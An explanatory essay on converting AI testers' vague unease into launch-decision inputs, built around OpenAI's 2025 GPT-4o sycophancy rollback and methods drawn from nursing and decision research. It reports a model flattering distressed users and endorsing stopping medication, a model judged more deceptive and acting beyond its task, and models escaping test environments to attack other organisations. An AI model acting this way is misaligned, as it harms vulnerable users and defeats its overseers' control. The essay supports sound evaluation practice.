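# Structured ways to turn reviewers' unease about an AI model into inputs for a launch decision

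## What a tester's unease contains and what a launch decision needs

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new version before they release it. Much of this testing produces numbers, such as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and results from A/B tests, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users who still have the old one. A number that a company uses to approve a release is a launch metric. People also test models by talking to them, and sometimes these testers sense that something is wrong before they can say what. Several methods can put that sense into a form that decision-makers can weigh against the metrics, though much of the evidence for them comes from medicine, spaceflight, intelligence work and decision research.

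OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes what happened. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version.

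The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering and agreeing with the user, even when this makes its answers less accurate or helpful. OpenAI admitted that the model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists exchanges that users reported. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

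The update had gone through four kinds of checks. OpenAI ran offline evaluations on sets of problems in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. In expert testing, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spent time with the model and judged how it felt to use, with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave) in mind. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The last check was a small A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) put the total number of signals on the order of hundreds.

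The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. One of the update's changes was a new reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers had improved.

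According to OpenAI's post, some of the testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Accounts of the episode tend to leave this out and present the testers as people who were right and went unheeded. Even if managers had given the warning full weight, they would have learned only that the model's manner had changed, not that it might cheer on someone who had stopped taking medication. Naming sycophancy would also have given OpenAI a specific behaviour to test for. The company had no pre-launch evaluation for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation.

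Their reporting, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, seems to conflict with the company's version. Employees called the candidate that won the A/B test HH. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had thought HH seemed off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the complaint was that HH was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters mention the channel before they describe the launch decision, but they don't say when it was opened. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's statement covers what testers flagged in hands-on testing, and a worry that staff discussed on Slack may never have reached the test results. The employees, who spoke months after the rollback, may also have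 remembered their unease as more specific than it was.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from proxy measurements or qualitative signals and A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. By July 2025, as Georgetown Law noted, the company had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*.

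The promise about qualitative signals is harder to check. OpenAI did shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests, which found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to act beyond the authorised task. Because those failures were measured, we can infer little from the case about what the company would do if the test results were good but the testers were uneasy.

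### The parts of a warning

A warning is a report by a reviewer that something about a model seems wrong, however vague the report may be. (Reviewers include testers and also the people who judge what testers find.) A complete one has five parts:

- what the tester saw;
- the conditions under which it happened;
- the harm it might lead to;
- how sure the tester is;
- what would change the tester's mind.

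These five parts make up the warning's content. A colleague needs the observation and the conditions to reproduce the behaviour, and a manager needs the harm and the degree of certainty to decide how much to give up in response. The last part, a result that would put the worry to rest, is easy to forget. If the tester can't name one, the company can resolve the worry only by cancelling the launch. The warning loses content whenever one of the five parts is dropped as it moves from one form to another, such as from a conversation to a rating or from a memo to a slide.

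According to OpenAI's summary, the GPT-4o testers described what they saw only briefly, as a shift in tone and style, and perhaps hinted at how sure they were ("slightly"). OpenAI published nothing about the conditions in which the shift appeared, the harm it might cause or what would have reassured the testers. Their original notes may have contained more, since a summary can leave out detail.

The conditions behind a tester's unease deserve more attention than they usually get, because a report that a model "feels off" omits what the tester asked and how they judged the answer. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", or informally judging a model by using it. It surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people recruited through social media, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark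 scores would suggest. The group is small and self-selected, and the figure doesn't show whether the feeling or the score was the better guide. The paper then analysed 40 public comparisons of models and found that people personalise both what they ask, such as the type of task and the background they supply, and how they judge the answer, for instance by its clarity, tone or fit with their work.

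An experiment in the same study suggests how much this omission can matter. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote standard coding problems to suit particular kinds of user, then had language models compare two systems' answers from that user's point of view. When the models compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o from a beginner's point of view, one system's share of wins rose from 9% on the original prompts to 94% on the personalised ones. Its share was 8% when the prompts were reworded without being personalised. The judges were language models and the tasks were short coding exercises, so the result does not carry over directly to a tester who dislikes a chatbot's manner. Still, it suggests that two careful testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of models without either making a mistake, and that a verdict is hard to use without knowing who the user was and what they wanted.

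A decision input is a statement that the people who approve a launch can compare with their other evidence. An A/B result already qualifies, because it compares the new version with the old one on a named quantity, using data from a known number of users. "Slightly off" has no baseline or count, and it doesn't favour any of the options, such as launching, launching to fewer people, fixing something or waiting. A decision input doesn't have to be a number. If a tester wrote that the new version had approved of stopping a prescribed drug in three conversations out of five, and that the old version had objected every time, a manager could compare that with the A/B result and argue about it. Whether decision-makers do better with words or with numbers is itself disputed.

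### Three ways a warning fails

Some warnings go unreported because the tester who notices something doubts it and keeps quiet. Lambert gives a plausible reason: odd-feeling models are common, it can be very hard to work out what is off about one, and people who try can talk themselves into believing the model is good or bad. How often testers at AI companies stay silent for this reason is unknown, and outsiders have little evidence for estimating it.

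Other warnings reach decision-makers but are too vague to use. By OpenAI's account, this was much of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

Executives can also override a clear warning. In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report that appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The emails concerned the company's precautions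 rather than a model's manner, but the employees named a problem and the executives gave a reason for overriding them.

Elicitation, which means asking people in a planned way what they have noticed, helps when testers stay silent or speak vaguely. An interview gives a hesitant tester an occasion to speak, and the interviewer can press a vague one for an example. A pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why, serves the same purposes. Elicitation only partly helps when a concern is outweighed. A specific warning is harder to dismiss than vague unease, and it may look more serious once somebody has spelled out the harm. But better questions would have done little for the two employees, because the executives had apparently understood their message. The employees lacked a procedure that obliged someone to act on the objection or answer it, which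 formal dissent procedures are meant to provide.

It therefore matters which account of the GPT-4o launch is right. If the testers had only a feeling about tone, an hour of good questions might have changed the outcome. If Model Behavior was already discussing sycophancy by name, the questions would have added less, and the weak point was how the company made the decision. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals is aimed at the second problem, but it sets no threshold for how strong a signal must be. Managers would need more detailed warnings wherever the threshold was set. If odd-feeling models are as common as Lambert thinks, letting any unease block a launch would stop a great many launches, while leaving the matter to judgment would put managers back where they were in April 2025.

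### When the unease is wrong

The GPT-4o case is famous because the testers turned out to be right. Launches where testers felt uneasy and nothing bad followed rarely get a post-mortem, so nobody outside the companies can say how often such unease is justified. A new style can feel wrong merely because it is new. Lambert suggested that the updated GPT-4o might have been a far better assistant for most interactions while failing at personal reflection and debate.

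Withholding a model also has drawbacks. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored access for paying subscribers. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* describes a man who credits the model with talking him out of suicide, and 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing. Delaying a launch by a week still does some harm, but less than this backlash suggests, because losing a model they rely on is probably harder on people than waiting for one they have never seen.

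The harm that a delay might prevent is also easy to misjudge. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. However, HH was in use for only a few days, and the reporters do not attribute these cases to it. In principle, waiting is worthwhile when the probability that the concern is real, multiplied by the harm that waiting would prevent, exceeds the loss from the delay. A vague warning includes neither the probability nor the harm, so the decision-makers have to estimate both with a favourable A/B result in front of them.

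### The example warning

In a hypothetical case, a company is five days from launching an update to its chatbot, and the new version did better in the A/B test. One tester writes only "it feels off when I sound upset".

The line contains slightly more than the reports that OpenAI described, because it names a condition. The condition is rough, since the tester does not say what they were upset about, or whether the trouble began with the first reply or after an hour. The tester also does not say what the model did. "Off" could mean that it flattered them, turned cold, lectured them, agreed with a rash plan or just wrote shorter sentences than before. The tester mentions no harm and does not say how certain they are or what would settle the matter.

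The A/B result also doesn't rule out the tester's worry. If upset users are in only a small share of conversations, even a serious failure with them would barely change the overall average, and some of them might give a thumbs-up to the reply that made things worse. Missing the launch date might be justified if the model endorses rash plans, but not if it just writes shorter sentences. With five days left, nobody at the company knows which of these the tester noticed, and the tester may not be sure either.

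## Interviews and checklists that turn a feeling into named signs

A tester who writes "it feels off when I sound upset" may have noticed something definite without being able to say what it was. Experts in other fields often sense a problem before they can give a reason, as when a firefighter feels that a house is dangerous or a nurse that a baby is ill. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain such feelings with the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the judgment comes to mind without the details that prompted it, which researchers call cues. A small child likewise recognises a dog without being able to list the features that distinguish it from a cat. If a feeling came from real cues, an interviewer may be able to recover them.

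Simply asking experts to explain their decisions doesn't work well. Kahneman and Klein warn against expecting people to accurately explain why they decided something. Experts who describe a procedure to beginners also typically omit about 70% of the decisions needed to complete it, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), a review of medical research. In one assessment of surgical teaching, surgeons described 22% more steps on average when prompted with structured questions, so prompting probably recovers only part of what is missing.

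### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one real incident. Klein and two colleagues published it in 1989, building on a technique from the 1950s, and researchers have used it with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, paramedics and computer programmers. Militello (1995) used it in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study how 19 nurses at three hospitals recognised necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns that kills 20 to 40% of those who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Each interview took one and a half to two hours.

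The interviewer starts by choosing an incident. Militello asked each nurse to recall a time when they had suspected the disease and been right. Asking about a particular baby encourages nurses to draw on memory instead of giving a textbook answer about how they recognise the disease. Other researchers ask for a hard case. The ten specialists in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* each described a recent patient who had been difficult to diagnose or treat.

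The interviewer and the expert then build a timeline and mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed. Incidents in Militello's study had 3.8 such points on average, and at least one had 11. The timeline helps by taking experts back to what they knew at each stage, because people who know how a story ended tend to tell it as if the ending had been obvious.

At each point on the timeline, the interviewer probes for cues by asking what the person saw or heard, what they suspected, what they expected to happen next, and how this differed from normal. The answers can be more ordinary than the original feeling suggested, such as a belly that measured slightly larger than before.

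The interviewer also asks what a novice would have missed. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* explains that the method is particularly meant to bring out cues that less experienced staff might overlook, and the question encourages experts to mention things that seem too obvious to say. Their answers about novices are still guesses. Militello compared 14 highly experienced nurses with five who had one to three years in neonatal intensive care, and was surprised to find few differences in how they assessed the disease. She suggested that two years of nursing, which all five had, might be enough to learn how to assess it.

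Militello then asked for two more incidents, one in which the nurse's hunch was wrong and one in which the nurse missed the disease. Anyone who borrows the method should keep these questions, because an interviewer who hears only about successes can't tell a reliable sign from one that healthy babies also show.

The interviews produced a rough rule for when to act. When one or two early digestive signs appear, an experienced nurse begins to suspect the disease and looks for more signs. If two or more early signs appear together with signs of infection, the nurse will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. A single late sign, such as a hard abdomen, calls for immediate attention. The combination matters because the individual signs are ambiguous. Nurses mentioned an increase in girth at 29% of the points where their concern was at the lowest of four levels, and at 19% of the points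 where it was at the highest. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early from late.

Someone still has to interpret what an expert says in an interview. Two raters independently coded 24 of the 117 points in Militello's timelines, and she measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was about 0.81 for both the cues and the nurse's level of concern, but only 0.50 for the nurse's actions. Different readers can therefore find much the same signs in an interview, at least when the experts are discussing a well-defined disease.

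### The nurses who recognised infection early

The best-known use of the method is a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. They interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it, but when asked about specific incidents they described signs including poor muscle tone, oedema (swelling caused by fluid) and what they called "sick eyes". *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that 36% of the cues that led them to a correct diagnosis appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. Kahneman and Klein add that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on experience with adults might have found them reassuring. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings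 with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme.

The 36% figure is good evidence that experts notice things the books leave out. It is weaker evidence of how well the new signs predict infection, because it comes from cases in which the nurses were right. To measure that, someone would also have to count how often healthy babies have "sick eyes". Nurses at another hospital agreed, which helps, but colleagues can share a mistaken belief.

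Interviews produce candidate signs, which still need testing. Research on seriously ill children has used both steps. For *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection* (2005), Van den Bruel, Bruyninckx and colleagues interviewed parents and physicians to find signs that might have diagnostic value. Van den Bruel also ran a prospective study, which recorded observations before anyone knew the outcome. According to *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, 121 physicians saw 3,981 children, and the study assessed the physician's sense that "something is wrong" alongside physiological measurements and the parents' concern.

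### What a gut feeling is worth

In the BMJ in 2012, Van den Bruel and colleagues examined cases in which a clinician judged that a child's illness was not severe but still felt that something was wrong. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* reports that this feeling was linked to a higher risk of serious illness, and that acting on it could have caught two of the six cases that clinicians missed, while raising 44 false alarms. The signal's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that would have been right, was therefore two in 46, or about 4%.

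That sounds poor, but serious illness was very rare among these children. A likelihood ratio takes the rarity out of the comparison. It divides how often a signal appears when the problem is real by how often it appears when there is no problem. The feeling arose in two of the six missed cases, or 33%. Suppose, for round numbers, that 3,300 other children turned out not to be seriously ill, so that the 44 false alarms are 1.33% of them. Then:

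likelihood ratio = (2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,300) = 0.333 ÷ 0.0133 = 25

The odds after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Before anyone reports a feeling, the odds of serious illness are 6 to 3,300, or 1 to 550. Multiplying by 25 gives 1 to 22, or two real cases to 44 false alarms. The feeling has raised the probability from about 0.2% to about 4%. Even a highly informative signal can be wrong most of the time if what it warns of is rare enough.

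The absence of such a feeling is only weakly reassuring. Four of the six missed children did not prompt it, and neither did 3,256 of the 3,300 who were well. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.68, which lowers the odds only from 1 in 550 to about 1 in 800. All of these figures rest on very few cases. If one more of the six missed children had prompted the feeling, the likelihood ratio for its presence would have been 37.5, and with one fewer it would have been 12.5.

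Whether 44 false alarms are too many depends on the consequences of each one. A second examination is a small burden compared with a missed case of sepsis. An extra afternoon of testing may likewise be a small burden compared with a harmful launch, but cancelling the launch is not. A tester's unease is therefore a much stronger reason to test further than to change the release date.

Other studies are less favourable. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether a child came back in a worse state. The feeling may have carried no information, or the adjustment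 may have removed most of what it consists of, since pallor, wheezing and rapid breathing all contributed to it. Treatment may also have kept some of the children from getting worse. If the signs do account for the feeling, that is slightly encouraging for interviewers, who aim to replace a feeling with its signs.

Experience appears to matter too. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, the sense that a child was seriously ill had limited value in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from trainee rather than senior paediatricians. A sense of reassurance did predict that the child had no such infection. Reassurance meant a positive impression that the illness would pass, not merely a lack of worry, so this finding doesn't contradict the arithmetic about silence. A company might therefore learn more by asking a tester "are you satisfied that this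 is fine?" than by noting that no one complained.

### Nurses' worry as a score and as a pattern in the records

*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospital early warning systems often include nurse worry as a criterion, and that staff use it to call for help when the other clinical markers show nothing. The paper adds that it isn't always clear what "worry" means.

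A Dutch systematic review led by Douw, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry, in ten groups. Nurses often described worrying before a patient's vital signs had changed. Most of the evidence was retrospective, though, so nurses who knew that a patient had later collapsed may have remembered being more worried than they were.

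The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score breaks worry down into nine indicators. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* lists them as breathing, circulation, rigors (shivering fits), mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of the illness, the patient's own feelings and the nurse's subjective observations. One argument for such a score is that vital signs can miss an emergency. A patient having a heart attack may score low on the standard British scale, which is based on vital signs and also raises many false alarms. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a retrospective study of surgical patients, found that a nurse-worry checklist could help staff identify patients with complications, and recommended using such observations alongside wireless sensors.

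Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided hindsight by recording worry in advance. Nurses on four Mayo Clinic units rated each patient's potential to deteriorate on a five-point scale at the start of a shift, and again if they noticed a change. According to the paper's full title, worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours. The data covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts, with 169 outcome events, or about one for every 184 patient-shifts. At that rate, if we borrow the likelihood ratio of 25 from the worked example, roughly seven alarms in eight would be false.

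*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that nurses often write their concerns into comments in the electronic record, where colleagues rarely see them. Without asking nurses to rate anything, a system called CONCERN looks for patterns in this record-keeping that predict how patients fare, and shows the resulting risk score to doctors and nurses. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole groups rather than individual patients to use the system or do without it. The planned outcomes included deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests and unexpected transfers to intensive care. The work has since appeared in Nature Medicine, and *Nurses as guardians of time* presents it as an example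 of how nurses' continuous observation can help predict deterioration in real time.

Unlike the gut-feeling studies, the trial tests the whole chain from a nurse's concern to a doctor's response. A difference in deaths would therefore show that passing the concern on changes patients' outcomes, but not how often a single alert is right. An AI company could try something similar, because a tester who keeps returning to one kind of conversation, or writes unusually long notes about it, may be worried before they say so. It is unknown whether these patterns predict anything about a model, and testers might change their habits if they learned that managers were watching for them.

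### Whether testers' intuition deserves trust

Nurses' worry may be informative because of the conditions in which nurses learn. Kahneman, who had documented errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied its successes, agreed that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, with stable relationships between cues and what happens next. It also requires long enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those relationships. Medicine and firefighting are regular enough, but the future prices of individual stocks and the long-term course of politics are not.

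Testers seem to work in a regular environment when they make short-range judgments. A model that drops one objection under pressure will probably drop another, and the tester can find out in minutes. A model's manner is much more loosely related to whether it harms users, since harm depends on who they are and what else is happening in their lives. Patterns that testers learned on one model may also hold less well on the next.

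Testers get less practice at recognising trouble than neonatal nurses, who see many sick infants. Experienced testers have had many conversations with models, but they have seen few launches, and fewer that went badly. Feedback is the weakest point. The GPT-4o testers learned within days that something was wrong because users complained in public, but a tester whose company fixes a behaviour before release never finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. If the company releases the model without the fix and a few people are harmed in private conversations, the tester may not hear about that either.

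Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he suspected. A tester who suspects a model of flattery could make a similar mistake by writing in a way that invites it. A colleague who doesn't know about the suspicion could hold some of the conversations to guard against this.

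Skill in one task doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. A tester who is excellent at judging answers about code may have no special ability to judge how a chatbot treats someone in distress. Predicting how distressed people will fare may be hard for anyone. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that listed clinical psychology and psychiatry among the professions whose experienced practitioners performed poorly. Asking how strongly the tester feels doesn't help, because a correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one. A tester's confidence is informative only if someone has checked their stated probabilities against outcomes.

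By these criteria, a tester who reports that a model behaves unlike the ones they know deserves more trust than one who predicts that it will hurt people. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of expertise. A company could copy the Mayo Clinic and ask testers for a worry rating after every session, which would be a cheap way to start measuring how often their hunches prove correct.

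### The interview applied to the example warning

The tester in the example warning has held 40 conversations with the new version, and the company has kept the logs. The nurses lacked this advantage because nobody could replay what they had seen.

The interviewer asks which conversation prompted the line "it feels off when I sound upset". The tester remembers playing someone who had quarrelled with a manager and wanted to resign that night, with no savings and no other job. They open the log together and build a timeline, counting each message and its reply as one turn. Early on, the model suggested waiting until morning. At turn 23 it stopped mentioning the risks, and at turn 26 it offered to write the resignation letter.

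When the interviewer asks what changed at turn 23, the tester first says that the tone "went soft". On rereading the conversation, the tester sees that the user had given no new reason for resigning and had only repeated how upset they were, and that the model had given way to this distress. The tester thinks a novice would have read the last reply, found it kind and well written, and moved on. The interviewer also asks for a hunch that was wrong, and the tester picks another conversation that had felt cold, though the log shows only shorter sentences. The two of them then read the rest of the logs for missed cases and find two more conversations in which the model gave way, one of which the tester hadn't noticed at the time.

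The tester now reports that in three of 40 conversations, always after the twentieth turn, the new version gave in to a distressed user. This warning contains an observation and its conditions, and it suggests a harm, that someone might take a rash step with the model's encouragement. The tester can also say what would change their mind: if the old version gives in just as often, the update hasn't made things worse. The tester hasn't yet said how sure they are.

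The behaviour appeared in three of 40 conversations, or 7.5%, but that isn't the rate real users would see, because the tester chose what to talk about. Many of the conversations may also have been too short or too calm for the problem to arise. If only six involved an upset user and went past turn twenty, and all three cases were among them, the rate under those conditions would be half. The interviewer should count the conversations that met those conditions before anyone builds a test from the finding.

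### What a fixed checklist would miss

The company could instead have given its testers a checklist with questions such as whether the model flattered the user, insulted them or gave dangerous medical advice. Checklists are quicker than interviews, and their consistency can make judgments more accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the same evidence in the same way each time. A company that has found good signs should therefore apply them consistently rather than rely on each tester's mood.

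In the example, though, the model could pass every item on the checklist, because its final replies were polite and none contained medical advice. The fault was the change between its early replies and those after turn twenty, and scoring one reply at a time misses that change. The studies reviewed in *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found that nurses, by contrast, attend to patterns of subtle cues over time and constantly compare a patient's present state with the previous one. A tester who fills in the form after five turns would also stop too early to see the model give way.

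The company could add a checklist item for whether the model abandoned an earlier position without a new reason, and require some long conversations. That would catch this failure the next time, but probably not the next unfamiliar one. Similarly, a checklist drawn from the medical literature would have left out more than a third of the cues the neonatal nurses used. The Dutch score partly allows for this by including the nurse's subjective observations among its indicators. A tester's checklist could end with a blank line for anything else that seemed wrong, and an entry there would be a reason to interview the tester.

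## Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, each team member imagines that the plan has failed and writes down why. This collects doubts from the whole team at once, whereas an interview helps a tester only if someone thinks to hold one. Gary Klein, who also helped develop the critical decision method, created the exercise more than 30 years ago.

McDermott (2023), who works at the American research organisation MITRE, watched Klein demonstrate the need for pre-mortems at a workshop in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked whether they had any questions or comments. Nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, many people raised their hands, including McDermott. She had noticed the odd order of events but assumed Klein had a reason for it. A tester who gets a strange reply from a new model may likewise assume that the designers intended it.

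### How it differs from similar exercises

In a pre-mortem, a team examines an imagined failure, rather than a real one as in OpenAI's post-mortem after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The team can still change its plan, but it has no evidence from a real failure to work with.

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) tells the leader to announce that the project has failed and ask what went wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary risk brainstorm. Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. According to *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service leaflet based on a book by Klein, he presents the failure as fact because people who list possible problems still assume that the plan will work, and so unconsciously restrict their thinking.

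A devil's advocate is one person who argues against a plan, whether or not they believe their own argument. In a pre-mortem, everyone criticises the plan and can say what they really think. That may be an advantage, since the business professor Dan Lovallo argues in McKinsey's *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track* that having people argue against what they truly believe is ineffective.

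### Klein's procedure

The exercise begins with a briefing, because people can't explain the failure of a plan they don't understand. Some teams also invite an outsider. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a report by US Department of Energy contractors, recommends adding a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. The report draws on pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility that began using them soon after Klein's article appeared.

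The leader then announces the failure. In one version, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a complete and embarrassing disaster but not its cause. EFCOG believes people who accept this premise feel less guilty about naming flaws, which might otherwise sound like criticism of a colleague.

Next, everyone silently writes down reasons for the imagined failure. The Weather Service allows three minutes, and Savannah River up to 20. In an open discussion, the most vocal people tend to dominate, and the others follow them or go off on a tangent. Writing alone lets quieter members finish their own thoughts. Klein especially wants reasons that people would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. At one large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest in it waned when the chief executive retired.

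The members then take turns reading out one reason each until they have used up their lists. A facilitator writes each reason on a board that everyone can see. Taking turns gives everyone something to contribute, because a first speaker who read out a whole list might cover everything the next person had written.

Finally, the team returns to the plan. The Weather Service tells the team to deal with the two or three items of greatest concern, hold another meeting about the rest, and reread the list every three or four months. McDermott also has each person spend another two minutes writing down what they could do to reduce the chance of a fiasco.

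Klein has the project manager read out their reasons first. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a project leader who did this to assure everyone that the meeting was about honest disclosure. But Lovallo says neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. A company can follow both recommendations by having an outsider run the meeting and the manager read first. Everyone has already written down their reasons by then, so the manager can't influence what people write. The manager could still influence which reasons people read out, so the outsider might collect the sheets.

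Klein illustrates the benefit with a military software project. One team member, who had said nothing throughout a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops that soldiers used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise gave both him and the developers a reason to speak. Klein chose the story to promote his method, though, so we can't infer from it how often a session goes this well.

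### Whether it finds better reasons or only more of them

Klein's article cites one experiment, which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes by 30%. *The premortem*, a textbook chapter, instead reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the additional ones may not identify real problems.

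Klein's version has nevertheless spread. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it when recommending pre-mortems to designers. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* goes further and reports a 30% gain in accuracy. A manager who relied on either paper would expect more from pre-mortems than the 1989 experiment supports.

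A later experiment by Gallop and colleagues, published in 2016, did assess quality. According to *The premortem*, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. They counted a risk as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both.

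The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding "black swans", hard-to-predict events that could be catastrophic. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could check the teams' lists against dangers that the original planners had missed. This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can uncover real dangers. But 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis on this research, also claims superiority only "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that the pre-mortem didn't do better in all of them.

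*Premortem light* (2016) examined what teams did after planning. Forty-eight officer cadets at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual plan check for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made fewer errors, were less likely to fixate while solving a problem, and took no longer overall. Every team used both methods, so stronger teams using the pre-mortem can't explain the result. However, cadets find out almost at once whether a plan has worked, while a company may need weeks to learn that its model has harmed someone.

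None of these experiments involved a decision to launch an AI model.

### What happened at Savannah River

The largest set of field data comes from 39 sessions at Savannah River. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. A typical session lasted about three hours. EFCOG concluded that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but it had no control group and gave no figures for the other techniques.

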